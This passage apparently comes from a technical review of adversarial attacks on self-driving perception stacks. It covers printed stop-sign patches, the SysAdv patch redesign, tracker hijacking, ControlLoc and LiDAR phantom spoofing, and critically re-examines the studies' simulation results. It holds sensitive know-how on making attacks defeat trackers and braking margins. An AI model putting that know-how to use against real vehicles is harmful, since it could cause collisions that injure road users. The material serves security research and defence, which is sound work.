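To illustrate the effect, suppose that frames come in blocks of four and that the detector either detects the sign throughout a block or misses it throughout, each with a probability of 50 percent. One detected block is enough to create a track, and the 31 frames contain seven full blocks, so the chance of a track is 99 percent, compared with 65 percent when each frame's outcome is drawn independently. In the gentle-braking case, which has two full blocks, the chance rises from 27 to 75 percent. Deletion also becomes easier,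 because six misses in a row take about 22 frames on average instead of 126. Drawing each frame's outcome independently therefore makes tracks too hard to create and too hard to delete.

If errors are correlated over the whole approach because the attack's success depends on something constant, such as glare or a badly printed patch, the track forms in half of the approaches regardless of how hard the vehicle can brake.

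Detection rates also change with distance. For one published patch against the YOLO v5 detector, Wang and colleagues measured detection rates of 0 percent beyond 35 metres, 4 percent between 35 and 30 metres, 48 percent between 30 and 25, and 88 percent between 25 and 20. The attack therefore weakens as the vehicle nears the minimum braking distance. If the calculation uses these rates and treats frames within each range as independent, the track still forms before 20.4 metres in about 83 percent of approaches.

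A vehicle whose braking is limited to 3.4 m/s² would have no track of the sign at 36 metres under this attack. It would hardly ever have one without the attack either, because the detector never detected the clean sign beyond 40 metres and detected it in only 25 percent of frames between 40 and 35 metres. On these assumptions, nearly every violation at that setting would also occur without the attack. The formula is evidently too pessimistic about gentle braking, since the vehicle often stopped at that setting even under attack in Wang and colleagues' simulations, covered in the next section.

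### How the tracker can prolong an error

Jia and colleagues designed an attack that exploits the tracker's tolerance of errors. Trackers commonly match detections to tracks by how much each detected box overlaps with each predicted box. The attack erases the real box and adds a similar one slightly to the side, close enough that the tracker still assigns it to the old track. From this shift, the Kalman filter estimates a false sideways velocity for the track.

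The attack can then stop. The old track keeps drifting at the false velocity. If it has moved far enough, the real car's next detection no longer matches it. The tracker then keeps the drifting track for $R$ frames and treats the real car as a new object, which gets a track only after $H$ frames. Jia and colleagues call this tracker hijacking.

The test used 20 video clips, hand-picked from a random sample of 100 in the Berkeley Deep Drive dataset. The attack needed two to three consecutive frames on average and almost always succeeded with three. An attack that only erased the box succeeded at most 25 percent of the time unless it lasted for $R$ frames. The result depends on the filter's assumed measurement noise, because a filter that assumes less noise gives detections more weight and so shifts further towards a false one. With typical noise settings, a single frame was enough in 30 to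 50 percent of cases.

The two uses that Jia and colleagues propose probably differ in how dangerous they are. If the attack moves the track of a parked car into the lane, the planner receives a phantom car for up to two seconds with $R = 60$, which is long enough for hard braking. If the attack moves the track of the car ahead out of the lane, the real car is missing for only 0.2 seconds with $H = 6$. A vehicle at 35 mph covers about three metres in that time, so it would crash only if it were following very closely or the attack were repeated. The study counted broken matches between objects and tracks in recorded video with digital patches. It did not test either outcome in a moving vehicle.

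A designer can't remove this weakness by choosing different thresholds. Raising $R$ protects real objects from missed detections but keeps a hijacked track alive for longer. Raising $H$ filters out phantoms but delays every new track, including the one for a real car after a hijack.

### The error propagation graph

In their survey of sensor attacks, Zhang and colleagues use a System Error Propagation Graph to trace how errors spread through the whole stack. Its nodes represent the physical attack, the errors in each module and the physical consequence, such as a collision or hard braking. An edge means that one error can cause another. An edge can have several starting points, for example when an error after fusion requires errors in both the camera and the LiDAR.

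Besides precision, continuity and intensity, the attributes of each attack or error include the distance between the vehicle and the place where the attack takes effect (close, medium or far), whether the error changes over time, and how strongly the attack depends on the driving scenario. Each edge has conditions for an error to pass to the next module. A tracking error, for instance, may require detection errors that last for more than one frame (continuity that is not "low"). By default, the new error inherits the attributes of the one that caused it. If no path from the attack to a consequence has all its conditions met, the attack is unlikely to work as its designers claim.

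The grades are qualitative, and Zhang and colleagues present them as a coarse categorisation. They asked 15 security experts to each review a graph of an attack paper they had written or knew well. At least 90 percent rated the graphs correct or largely correct on every aspect, but only 53 percent approved of how the graphs represent uncertainty. The graphs cannot contain loops, so they leave out the feedback from the vehicle's motion to its sensors. They can show which step probably makes an attack fail, but not how often a vehicle would crash.

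### Where fusion and planning absorb errors

Sensor fusion blocks many attacks because an object missing from the LiDAR data may still be visible to the camera. Suppose an attack makes the LiDAR detector miss a car in 90 percent of frames, the camera detector misses it in 5 percent, and the two err independently. If the fusion software keeps every object that either sensor detects, it misses the car in only 4.5 percent of frames. In the revised version of their survey, Zhang and colleagues found that researchers had tested only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localization under fusion, compared with 3 of 47 in an earlier version.

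Fusion would not necessarily have defeated the other 55, because some attacks use an object shaped to fool both sensors and others manipulate the LiDAR data so that it dominates the combined result. The outcome also depends on the fusion rule. The tracker in *Multi-Object Tracking with Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Driving* starts a track only when camera and LiDAR both detect the object. This is a good defence against phantoms, but an attack that hides a real object from just one sensor can prevent its track from forming. In the example above, both sensors would detect the car in fewer than 10 percent of frames.

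How prediction absorbs errors depends on the product. According to Zhang and colleagues, Apollo smooths each object's trajectory before predicting its path, and may not predict a path for an object that is moving too slowly. It uses its neural predictor, the kind that earlier studies fooled, only if the object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Otherwise it relies mainly on the lanes. One published attack places objects around a parked car so that errors in the car's detected position make the predictor expect it to move. Zhang and colleagues argue that this attack would fail against Apollo because Apollo wouldn't predict a parked car's path. They infer this from Apollo's design and do not report testing the attack on it.

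Planning absorbs errors that do not affect the vehicle's path. A false box beside the road usually changes nothing, as in the KITTI experiments in the previous section, although an overly cautious planner may stop for a harmless object there. A planner can also compensate for a late detection by braking harder. In the stop-sign example, a planner that normally brakes at 3.4 m/s² would start braking 36 metres from the line. If the track forms only at 25 metres, the vehicle can still stop at the line by braking at 4.9 m/s². Maximum braking shortens the stopping distance by 15.6 metres compared with gentle braking, which compensates for about one second of missed detections, provided the planner is allowed to brake that hard.

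Many errors also cause harm only in certain scenarios. Failing to detect a stop sign has an obvious consequence, but few studies have examined what happens when a vehicle misreads other signs. Late detection is dangerous only at certain relative speeds, and a false prediction matters only if the predicted path crosses the vehicle's own. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such indirect errors cause braking or collisions only in carefully designed scenarios. They contrast these with direct errors, such as a phantom object in the lane, which usually have an obvious effect on planning.

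### Where tracking and prediction amplify errors

Zhang and colleagues also find that tracking and prediction can amplify detection errors rather than absorb them. Their main example is a ghost vehicle, which an attacker creates by firing timed laser pulses at the LiDAR. Placing the ghost right in front of the attacked vehicle is the most direct way to cause hard braking, but this is difficult within about five metres. A real car that close would reflect many laser pulses, and the attacker can inject only a limited number of false points over a limited angle.

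In another path through the graph, the attacker places the ghost farther away and moves it a little with each scan. The tracker assigns it a velocity, and the predictor extends its motion. If the forecast crosses the vehicle's path, the planner brakes hard, so the attacker never has to put a false point close to the vehicle. For example, if the LiDAR makes 10 scans per second and the ghost moves 10 centimetres sideways per scan, the tracker estimates a sideways speed of 1 m/s. A three-second forecast then places the ghost three metres to the side, almost a full lane width.

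But the attack has to be precise and last for many scans. In an earlier study, sustaining a prediction error for six frames was much harder than causing one in a single frame. The example also assumes a stack that fuses camera and LiDAR data, so the stack has to accept the ghost even though the camera images show no car. In Apollo, smoothing might remove part of the sideways motion, and on a marked road the lane-based predictor might predict that the ghost will stay in its lane. Whether a stack amplifies or absorbs the error therefore depends on details that differ between products.

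Zhang and colleagues showed that later stages can amplify a detection error, using recorded drives from the nuScenes dataset and a stack they assembled from separate research models for detection, tracking and prediction. In one experiment, they changed a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker handled the two classes separately, so it discarded the car's track and started a new one. The new track was too short for the predictor, so the car's forecast disappeared even though the detector had never lost the car. Apollo and Autoware also consider an object's type when matching detections to tracks, but they apply a penalty for a mismatch, and a close match in position might outweigh it.

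In another experiment, they shifted the vehicle's estimate of its own position by less than a metre. This made all other objects appear displaced, and in the case they present, the predictor wrongly forecast that another vehicle would accelerate towards the car carrying the sensors. Both experiments stop at prediction, without simulating the planner or the vehicle's response, so they show that errors can grow before reaching the planner, but not that those errors cause a collision.

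## Simulations that inject measured detection errors: stop signs and pedestrians

The main example of error injection is the stop-sign study by Wang and colleagues. A year earlier, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2022) reported that two well-known attacks did not make a simulated vehicle run a stop sign at the usual speeds, in a conference poster titled *On the System-Level Effectiveness of Physical Object-Hiding Adversarial Attack in Autonomous Driving*. The full study tests more attacks, explains why they fail and introduces a redesign called SysAdv, which often succeeds.

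### The printed signs

The study covers three versions of the fast object detector YOLO (v2, v3 and v5) and the slower Faster R-CNN. For each detector, the researchers chose the attack with the best published results, and they tested a second attack on YOLO v3. The attacks are RP2 (2018), SIB (2019) and FTE (2022), which all add a printed pattern to the sign.

Because the designers of these attacks could not supply their source code, Wang and colleagues rebuilt RP2 and FTE, and for SIB they printed images that its designers had shared. Their version of RP2 succeeded in 61.0 percent of frames within 30 feet, close to the 63.5 percent in the original paper. SIB did not work against their copy of Faster R-CNN, which detected the attacked sign in every frame up to 40 metres, so the results for that combination are weak evidence of what a working attack would do.

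The researchers filmed the full-size signs at the roadside with a phone on sunny days. They moved the camera along the lane, as a car would, whereas earlier studies had moved it straight towards the sign. They divided the approach from 45 metres to 4 metres into nine distance bands and used at least 400 frames for each detection rate. A vehicle travelling at 50 mph or less can stop within 45 metres, and at 4 metres the stop line is out of the camera's view.

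Detection rates in percent, rounded:

| Distance (m) | YOLO v2: clean / RP2 | YOLO v3: clean / SIB / FTE | YOLO v5: clean / FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 | 100 / 58 | 100 / 94 / 90 | 100 / 91 |
| 5–10 | 100 / 90 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| 10–15 | 71 / 76 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| 15–20 | 31 / 35 | 100 / 90 / 87 | 100 / 100 |
| 20–25 | 0 / 0 | 80 / 38 / 43 | 99 / 88 |
| 25–30 | 0 / 0 | 12 / 0 / 1 | 89 / 48 |
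| 30–35 | 0 / 0 | 7 / 0 / 0 | 52 / 4 |
| 35–40 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 / 0 | 25 / 0 |
| 40–45 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Wang and colleagues report component-level success rates of 71 percent for RP2 on YOLO v2, 53 percent for each of the two attacks on YOLO v3, 41 percent for FTE on YOLO v5 and 5 percent for SIB on Faster R-CNN. Each figure is the plain average of the miss rates in the nine bands, so it includes frames in which the detector would have missed a clean sign. The attacks were therefore much weaker than these rates suggest, even before tracking and planning are considered. The same average for clean signs is 66 percent for YOLO v2, 44 percent for YOLO v3 and 26 percent for YOLO v5. RP2 added only about five percentage points, and between 10 and 20 metres YOLO v2 detected the attacked sign slightly more often than the clean one. The attacks added about 9 points on YOLO v3 and 15 on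 YOLO v5.

### Why the simulated vehicle still stopped

The simulated vehicle drove through a map of San Francisco in the SVL simulator, at noon in clear weather. It ran the stack of separate components described in the first section. The tracker received the sign's position except in frames that the simulation randomly dropped at the measured miss rates. The researchers made ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph, each from a different starting position, and counted a violation whenever the vehicle passed the stop line.

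In the simulations, none of the five combinations of attack and detector caused a violation. In every case, the tracker had a track of the sign before the vehicle reached its minimum braking distance. At 30 mph, for example, that distance is about 15 metres. Between 20 and 15 metres, YOLO v3 detected the SIB sign in 90 percent of frames, which was enough to maintain the track. SIB suppressed most detections farther away, but missing the sign there still left the vehicle enough distance to stop.

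### How SysAdv changes the training of a patch

To make a patch, an attacker pastes it onto images of the sign at many sizes and adjusts its colours until the detector fails on average. Wang and colleagues write this as

$$\arg\min_{p_a}\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim S}\big[\mathcal{L}(M(p_a,O,s,B))\big],$$

where $p_a$ is the patch, $O$ the sign, $B$ the background and $s$ the sign's size in pixels, drawn from a distribution $S$. The function $M$ puts the patch on the sign and the sign into the background, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is small when the detector misses the sign. SysAdv can use the loss of any existing attack. It changes the sizes in $S$ and the sign's position in the image.

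Its first idea concerns how often each size occurs. In a simple camera model, a sign of real size $L$ at distance $D$ has the size $s = Lf/D$ in the image, where $f$ is the focal length. A vehicle that starts at distance $D_0$ and drives at constant speed $v$, with a camera that takes $\eta$ frames per second, has captured

$$F(s) = \frac{\eta}{v}\left(D_0 - \frac{Lf}{s}\right) \quad\text{frames by the time the sign reaches size } s, \text{ so}\quad \frac{dF}{ds} = \frac{\eta L f}{v\,s^2}.$$

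The camera therefore captures many more frames in which the sign looks small than frames in which it looks large. SysAdv draws each size $s$ with a probability proportional to $1/s^2$, whereas the earlier attacks drew all sizes equally often. If the sizes range from 30 to 416 pixels, signs smaller than 100 pixels make up 18 percent of the training samples under uniform sampling and 75 percent under $1/s^2$ sampling. The researchers confirmed the shape of this distribution in 30 simulated approaches at 25 mph.

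The second idea is to train the patch only for the system-critical range, the distances at which a missed sign can still prevent the vehicle from stopping in time. Training for every distance can make the patch less effective in that range. In a purely simulated test of RP2 on YOLO v2, a patch trained on sizes from 30 to 416 pixels succeeded in 99 percent of frames between 4 and 5 metres, where the vehicle can no longer stop in time, but in at most 1 percent between 10 and 20 metres. A patch trained on sizes from 30 to 100 pixels succeeded in only 7 percent of frames between 4 and 5 metres, but in 68 percent between 10 and 15 metres and 81 percent between 15 and 20 metres.

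The researchers then printed and filmed new signs and repeated the simulation. The table gives the percentage of runs with a violation.

| Attack and detector | Speed (mph) | Original | $1/s^2$ only | Critical range only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2 | 25 | 0 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
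| FTE, YOLO v5 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 35 | 0 | 30 | 40 | 100 |

The average rises from zero to 72 percent, which Wang and colleagues describe as an increase of around 70 percent. The two ideas reach averages of 20 and 28 percent when used separately, and much of that comes from YOLO v2, the weakest detector.

SysAdv's success depends heavily on speed. The most convincing result is for YOLO v5 at 35 mph. This detector normally finds the sign in 99 percent of frames between 20 and 25 metres and in 89 percent between 25 and 30. SysAdv cut these rates to 7 percent and below 1 percent, and the vehicle ran the sign in all ten runs. At 25 mph the same patch caused no violations, because the vehicle needs only about 10 metres to stop, and between 10 and 15 metres the patch worked in just 4 percent of frames. Another patch, with smoother colour changes, caused a violation at this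 speed in only one of ten runs.

### Checking the claim against the study's own results

Wang and colleagues conclude that none of the representative earlier attacks can achieve any system-level effect. Their own results support a narrower claim.

The first set of results lists no benign violations for any detector at any of the three speeds. However, the SysAdv results leave out YOLO v2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLO v3 at 35 mph, and the researchers explain that they included only cases without benign violations. This implies that the omitted cases had benign violations, which conflicts with the first results if the zeros cover every speed. The detection rates also suggest that benign violations occurred. YOLO v2 never detected a clean sign beyond 20 metres, and a vehicle at 35 mph needs 20.4 metres to stop even when braking at 6.0 m/s², so a vehicle using YOLO v2 at that speed should run clean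 signs as well. The text limits the original finding to cases in which the benign vehicle performs well, so the zeros probably cover only those cases.

Excluding the three omitted settings and the failed attack on Faster R-CNN, the finding is based on 80 runs in eight settings, with no violations. If the runs are independent, the average violation rate is below 3.7 percent with 95 percent confidence. Each setting had only ten runs, so the bound for any single setting is 26 percent. This is good evidence that these attacks rarely work under these conditions, but it can't rule out an occasional violation.

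The results also depend on braking. The researchers reran FTE on YOLO v5 at 35 mph with the three $(H, R)$ settings for creating and deleting tracks and the two decelerations from the previous section.

| Tracker settings $(H, R)$ | Deceleration (m/s²) | Violations, original FTE (%) | Violations, SysAdv (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 6) | 3.4 | 20 | 100 |
| (4, 6) | 6.0 | 0 | 100 |
| (3, 5) | 3.4 | 50 | 100 |
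| (3, 5) | 6.0 | 0 | 90 |
| (4, 40) | 3.4 | 40 | 100 |
| (4, 40) | 6.0 | 0 | 100 |

With gentle braking, the vehicle ran the stop sign in 11 of 30 runs under the unmodified attack. Either this earlier attack did have a system-level effect, or the vehicle would have run the sign without it. The study lists no runs without an attack for these settings, so its results don't show which explanation is correct.

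The previous section's calculation does not settle the question either. It implies that a vehicle strictly limited to braking at 3.4 m/s² would have run the stop sign every time, but the vehicle stopped in 19 of 30 runs. It probably braked harder than 3.4 m/s² when it detected the sign late, in which case it might also have stopped for every clean sign.

The differences between trackers are probably due to chance. Two of the trackers need four detections to create a track and differ only in how long they keep it. Keeping a track longer should prevent violations, but the tracker that deletes a track after 40 misses had four violations, and the one that deletes it after six had two. The choice of tracker has almost no effect on SysAdv, which hides the sign so consistently that a track rarely forms in time, so how long the tracker would keep it rarely matters.

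The pedestrian results fit the sweeping claim least. The researchers tested a published "adversarial T-shirt", whose print hides its wearer from person detectors. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the vehicle hit the pedestrian, again out of ten runs per setting.

| Detector | 25 mph: original / SysAdv | 30 mph: original / SysAdv | 35 mph: original / SysAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 20 / 50 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
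| YOLO v3 | 0 / 50 | 50 / 100 | 80 / 100 |
| YOLO v5 | 0 / 70 | 10 / 80 | 60 / 90 |

The unmodified T-shirt led to collisions in 47 percent of runs on average, and the SysAdv version in 82 percent. Wang and colleagues present this as evidence that their method also works on other objects, but the 47 percent rate means that an earlier attack had a large system-level effect even without SysAdv.

The results again include no benign baseline, so it is uncertain how much of the 47 percent is due to the T-shirt. YOLO v2 is the detector most likely to have led to collisions even without the attack, since it was too weak for the stop-sign comparison at 30 and 35 mph. When YOLO v2 is excluded, collisions still occurred in 20 of 60 runs with the unmodified T-shirt. The detection rates are also less realistic than those for the printed signs, because the researchers measured them digitally, on real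 footage in which they had marked where the pattern should go. *REAP*, a benchmark for patch attacks (Hingun, 2023), found that success in simpler digital simulations does not predict how well a patch works in practice.

Three earlier attacks on stop signs failed against a vehicle that could brake at 6.0 m/s² and reliably stopped for clean signs.

### ControlLoc: injecting a displaced track

*ControlLoc* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024), by an overlapping team, studied a different error. It developed a physical version of the tracker hijacking that Jia and colleagues had proposed. A patch on the back of a car makes the car's tracked position drift. The autonomous vehicle may then hit the car if the track drifts out of the lane, or stop unnecessarily if it drifts into the lane.

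On recorded driving video, the attack separated the target car from its track in 98.1 percent of cases, after 2.8 frames on average. With a 29-by-29-inch printed patch on a real sedan, it succeeded in 77.5 percent of video clips. The researchers modelled how the hijacked track moved in these physical tests and injected that movement into Apollo, which drove a simulated car in SVL. They ran each setting 20 times, and the runs without an attack had no collisions or needless stops.

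| Light in the physical test | Speed (km/h) | Needless stops (%) | Collisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 lux, inside a car park | 20 | 100 | 70 |
| 600 lux, inside a car park | 40 | 90 | 80 |
| 30,000 lux, on its roof | 20 | 95 | 60 |
| 30,000 lux, on its roof | 40 | 80 | 75 |

The headline figure of 81.3 percent is the average of all eight rates, so it mixes needless stops (91.3 percent) with collisions (71.3 percent). The text also gives a collision rate of 65 percent at 40 km/h, but in the table 65 percent is the average at 20 km/h, and the average at 40 km/h is 77.5 percent.

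These rates probably assume that the hijack has already succeeded. Ma and colleagues say they injected the track's location "after it has been hijacked", and the results under different lighting also suggest this. The patch worked more often in bright light than in dim light (85 against 70 percent), but the simulated vehicle failed less often with the tracks from bright light (78 against 85 percent). If the simulation does leave out failed hijacks, the chance that an attempted attack causes a collision is closer to 53 percent (the 75 percent physical success rate for this kind of attack multiplied by 71.3 percent). For needless stops, it would be about 73 percent.

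This also makes ControlLoc's 81.3 percent hard to compare with the zero for the earlier stop-sign attacks. Wang and colleagues injected errors before the tracker, which could then absorb them, whereas Ma and colleagues injected the error after the tracker, when the attack had already got past that defence. The collision rate also depends on how soon the stack creates a new track for the real car, which, by the estimate in the previous section, could take only a fraction of a second once the detector recovers. Ma and colleagues describe how they modelled the drifting track but not this recovery.

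In the published version of *ControlLoc* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a 32-inch monitor replaces the printed patch and plays an advertisement with four adversarial frames, one to shift the box and three to hide the car. The attack succeeded in 79 percent of clips across 72 combinations of position, light and background. The simulation now includes other traffic, rain and fog, and speeds up to 70 km/h, with ten runs per setting.

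The results in this version are inconsistent. The abstract gives 72.5 percent collisions and 96.3 percent needless stops, and the introduction gives their average, 84.4 percent. The detailed results give 72.1 and 82.9 percent, which average 77.5 percent. The collision rate is similar throughout, including in the 2024 version, but the needless-stop rate varies between 83 and 96 percent.

Whether a hijack is dangerous can depend on the vehicle's speed. Collisions generally became more likely as speed increased, since a slower vehicle may still be far enough from the car ahead to stop when the false track expires. Needless stops became less likely at high speed, because the vehicle could pass the parked car before the false track had moved far enough into the lane to make it stop.

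### What error injection can and cannot establish

The main advantage of error injection is that researchers can keep a measured error fixed and change one part of the vehicle. Wang and colleagues, for example, could change the deceleration without filming new signs. Researchers can also work backwards from the outcome to the error, as Ma and colleagues did when they calculated how far a track has to move, at each speed, to cause a collision or a stop. These thresholds do not depend on the patch, so other researchers can compare them with the displacement a future attack achieves.

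Results are most reliable when the injected detection rate is close to 0 or 100 percent. At rates in between, the assumption that frames are independent can change the outcome. For example, SysAdv reports an 80 percent violation rate for YOLO v5 at 30 mph. Between 20 and 15 metres, the detector detected the sign in 53 percent of frames. At 20 frames per second, the vehicle covers this stretch in about seven frames. If the tracker needs four detections in a row and frames are independent, a track forms in about 19 percent of approaches, which matches the simulated violation rate. If hits and misses instead came in blocks of four, one full block would fit into the stretch, and a track would form in about 53 percent of approaches. The violation rate would then drop from around 80 to around 47 percent with the same per-frame detection rate.

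This simple calculation doesn't reproduce every result. For YOLO v2 and a clean sign at 25 mph, it predicts violations in about four of ten runs, but the simulation had none. As with gentle braking, the simulated vehicle seems to have stopped more easily than its stated settings imply.

Wang and colleagues filmed each sign with one phone in sunny weather, and all ten runs of a setting use the same detection rates. The runs vary the starting position and the random misses but not the printing, the weather or the camera, so adding runs would not show whether the results hold when those change. A violation rate of 100 percent means that the simulated vehicle committed a violation in all ten runs with one particular sign, as filmed. The detection rates also vary only with distance, whereas on a real road a braking car tips forward, which changes the camera's angle, and a faster car may produce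 blurrier images.

SysAdv and ControlLoc both assume that the attacker has complete knowledge of the object detector, and in SysAdv the attacker must also estimate the vehicle's braking distance to choose the critical range. Both use a camera alone, so the results do not apply to a vehicle whose LiDAR could still detect the pedestrian or the car ahead.

The 2022 poster announced a test on a vehicle-sized research chassis, but the 2023 study doesn't include one, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge in it that the effect on real vehicles remains unclear. The work is hard for others to repeat because the project page still listed the code as "coming soon" in January 2026 and SVL is no longer maintained. The 2025 ControlLoc experiments use the same error-injection approach with new measurements, but they come from an overlapping team and test a different attack. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024)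 later tested commercial cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, which a later section covers, and found lower success rates than expected. They suggested that one major reason is that the cars have a memory for signs they have already detected, which the stack in the 2023 simulations lacked.

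## LiDAR spoofing tested in full driving stacks

The stop-sign and ControlLoc studies injected errors after detection. Researchers who study LiDAR spoofing usually alter the point cloud instead, so the false data affects tracking and planning only if it changes the detector's output. They differ in how much of the driving loop they tested. Some fed altered recordings to Apollo, one team altered the point cloud while a simulated vehicle was driving, and recent studies often test only detection.

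### How false returns create or hide objects

A LiDAR sends out a laser pulse, measures how long the echo takes to return and converts that time into a distance. An echo that arrives after 100 nanoseconds, for example, produces a point 15 metres away. If an attacker fires a laser at the sensor with the right timing, the sensor records a point where there is nothing. Enough of these points can form the rough shape of a car, and if the detector reports a car there, that false detection is called a phantom.

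The same kind of laser can also hide a real object. By default, most LiDARs keep only the strongest echo in each direction. The sensor and the driving software also discard echoes from very close by, since these may come from rain or the vehicle's own roof. An attacker can therefore send a strong pulse that imitates one of these close echoes. The sensor drops the weaker, genuine echo, and the close-range filter then removes the false one, so no point remains in that direction. *You Can't See Me* (Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2022) calls this a physical removal attack. Unlike a phantom, it doesn't require the detector to recognize false points as an object.

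Later sections cover what laser equipment can do to current sensors, how mirrors and specially shaped cones create phantoms without a laser, and attacks that delay genuine LiDAR data.

### Phantoms in recorded drives

In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019) first tried known spoofing patterns, such as a false wall, against Apollo's LiDAR detector. They varied the angle and shape, but it never detected an obstacle. One likely reason is that their equipment could cover only about eight degrees of the sensor's horizontal view, too little for the full outline of a nearby car.

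They then used their knowledge of Apollo's neural network to calculate where to place the false points. They tested this on 300 scans from a 30-second drive, trying to create a false obstacle 2 to 8 metres ahead. With 60 points, the most they could inject reliably, the attack succeeded about 75 percent of the time. Points calculated for one scan also worked more than 75 percent of the time, on average, over the next 15 scans, which span about 1.5 seconds.

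A 75 percent chance of successful spoofing per scan is probably enough to create a track. One of Apollo's tracker settings requires four consecutive detections, which would take about nine scans on average, or just under a second, if each scan's success were independent.

To test the effect on driving, the researchers fed a series of successfully altered scans to Apollo 3.0 in Sim-control, Apollo's built-in tool for replaying recorded drives. In one case, a phantom close in front of the moving vehicle made Apollo brake from 43 km/h to zero within a second. That is an average deceleration of about 12 m/s², more than an ordinary car can usually achieve even on a dry road. The simulated vehicle could stop this quickly because Sim-control has no physics engine and moves the vehicle exactly as planned. At the emergency deceleration of 7.5 m/s² used in the first section, the same stop would take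 1.6 seconds and 9.5 metres.

In the other case, the vehicle was waiting at a red light, and the phantom kept it there after the light turned green. By default, Apollo can drive around a stationary obstacle only if it is at least 15 metres away. The missing physics engine matters less here, because a stopped vehicle has no braking or steering to simulate.

These cases show that a phantom obstacle can reach Apollo's planner and make the vehicle stop. They don't show how often this happens, because the researchers selected scans in which the attack had already succeeded. Cao, Zhou and colleagues suggest that hard braking could cause a rear-end collision, but a replay can't test this because recorded traffic doesn't react to the vehicle's braking.

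Unlike the 2019 attack, the one developed by Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* does not require knowledge of the neural network. A real car may return only a few points because it is far away or partly hidden by another vehicle. Detectors learn to recognise these sparse patterns, but they do not check whether anything in the scene explains the missing points. An attacker can therefore copy the pattern of a partly hidden car and place it in plain view, close to the vehicle. The detectors also failed to distinguish a solid object from scattered points with the same overall shape.

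The success rates in that study measure whether detectors accept the phantom, not how often a vehicle would brake or crash.

Sun and colleagues also proposed defences that check for physically impossible occlusion. One of them, CARLO, rejects an object if too many laser pulses seem to have passed through it. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) found that this creates a new way to hide a real car. If the attacker places false points behind the car, CARLO rejects the car as a phantom. With 200 points, this worked on more than 40 percent of cars 50 metres away.

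### Phantoms that the camera seems to confirm

Hallyburton and colleagues mainly studied whether a camera protects against LiDAR spoofing. They first placed false LiDAR points without regard to the camera image. Three of the four fusion networks they tested (Frustum-PointNet, Frustum-ConvNet and AVOD) generally detected fewer than 5 percent of these fake objects. The fourth, EPNET, was more vulnerable, but nearly 40 percent of its detections were false even without an attack.

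A frustum attack exploits the fact that a single camera image doesn't directly measure distance. A box around a car in the image corresponds to a pyramid-shaped region of space, called a frustum, that extends from the camera through the car and beyond it. The attacker places false LiDAR points inside this region, in front of the real car or behind it. Because the camera detects a car in that direction, the software that combines camera and LiDAR data may treat the false points as part of that car.

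In one example, a real car 25 metres away returned 238 LiDAR points. The researchers added 20 points, scattered at random about 7 metres behind it. Frustum-PointNet then reported a car at the false position and none at the real one, the kind of displacement error that can make a vehicle brake too late.

The researchers tested seven perception networks with more than 75 million simulated attacks on KITTI scenes. For nearly every target car between 15 and 60 metres away, at least one combination of point count and position created a phantom, although Frustum-ConvNet was somewhat more resistant between 40 and 60 metres. This result is a best case for the attacker because it counts a car as vulnerable if any of the many combinations worked. A real attacker would have to choose one without knowing how the network would respond.

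### Why a phantom has to last and move plausibly

A phantom that appears in only one scan usually creates no track, but one that lasts and moves can make the predictor forecast a collision before the phantom gets close. In their survey of sensor attacks, Zhang and colleagues assume that tracking can also turn an intermittent detection error into a continuous one.

The motion has to be plausible because many trackers reject detections that are too far from the predicted position. Hallyburton and colleagues used a standard test of this kind. Let $e$ be the difference between the detected and predicted positions, and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix that describes how large such differences normally are. The tracker accepts the detection if

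$$e^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}e \le \tau ,$$

where $\tau$ is set so that 99 percent of genuine detections pass. For a single coordinate, the limit is about 2.6 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 0.5 metres, a phantom that jumps 7 metres from the prediction fails the test. One that is a metre off passes, and the Kalman filter adjusts the track's position and velocity accordingly. By repeating such steps, an attacker can gradually give the track a false speed.

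The researchers tested this with Frustum-PointNet and a Kalman filter, which received five detections per second. In the first scenario, the vehicle was at an intersection and a stationary car was 35 metres away. They injected ten clusters of points over two seconds, starting behind the stationary car and moving towards the vehicle. The detector and tracker accepted eight of them. The resulting track seemed to accelerate towards the vehicle, and its predicted impact was just over a second away.

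In the second scenario, the vehicle was following a car on a motorway, both at 25 m/s. Five clusters over one second made the car ahead seem to pull away. Hallyburton and colleagues argue that adaptive cruise control would then speed the vehicle up and bring it dangerously close to the car, but they didn't simulate the cruise control.

The danger would depend on how long the error lasted. If the vehicle accelerated at 1 m/s² for one second, it would close the gap by only half a metre. After five seconds, it would have closed it by 12.5 metres and be travelling 5 m/s faster than the car ahead. The attack would have to sustain the tracking error for that long.

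### A partly closed loop in Apollo

Hallyburton and colleagues also tested a phantom against Apollo in the LGSVL simulator, with a simulated camera and LiDAR. They could not find a way to alter the sensor data during the simulation, so they recorded a normal drive and added the false points to the recording. They then ran Apollo on the altered recording and sent the resulting control commands back to the simulator. Apollo detected the phantom as a nearby object, braked hard and stopped in its lane.

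The control commands were the same in the normal and attacked runs until emergency braking began, so up to that point the recording matches what the sensors would have recorded in a live simulation, apart from the false points. After that, the loop is open, because the vehicle slows down in the replay but Apollo calculated its commands from the sensor data of a vehicle that had kept driving. The test is good evidence that the phantom triggered emergency braking. It doesn't establish whether Apollo would have braked to a standstill or released the brakes as the view changed, or whether a following car would have hit the vehicle. It is also a single example, so it provides no success rate.

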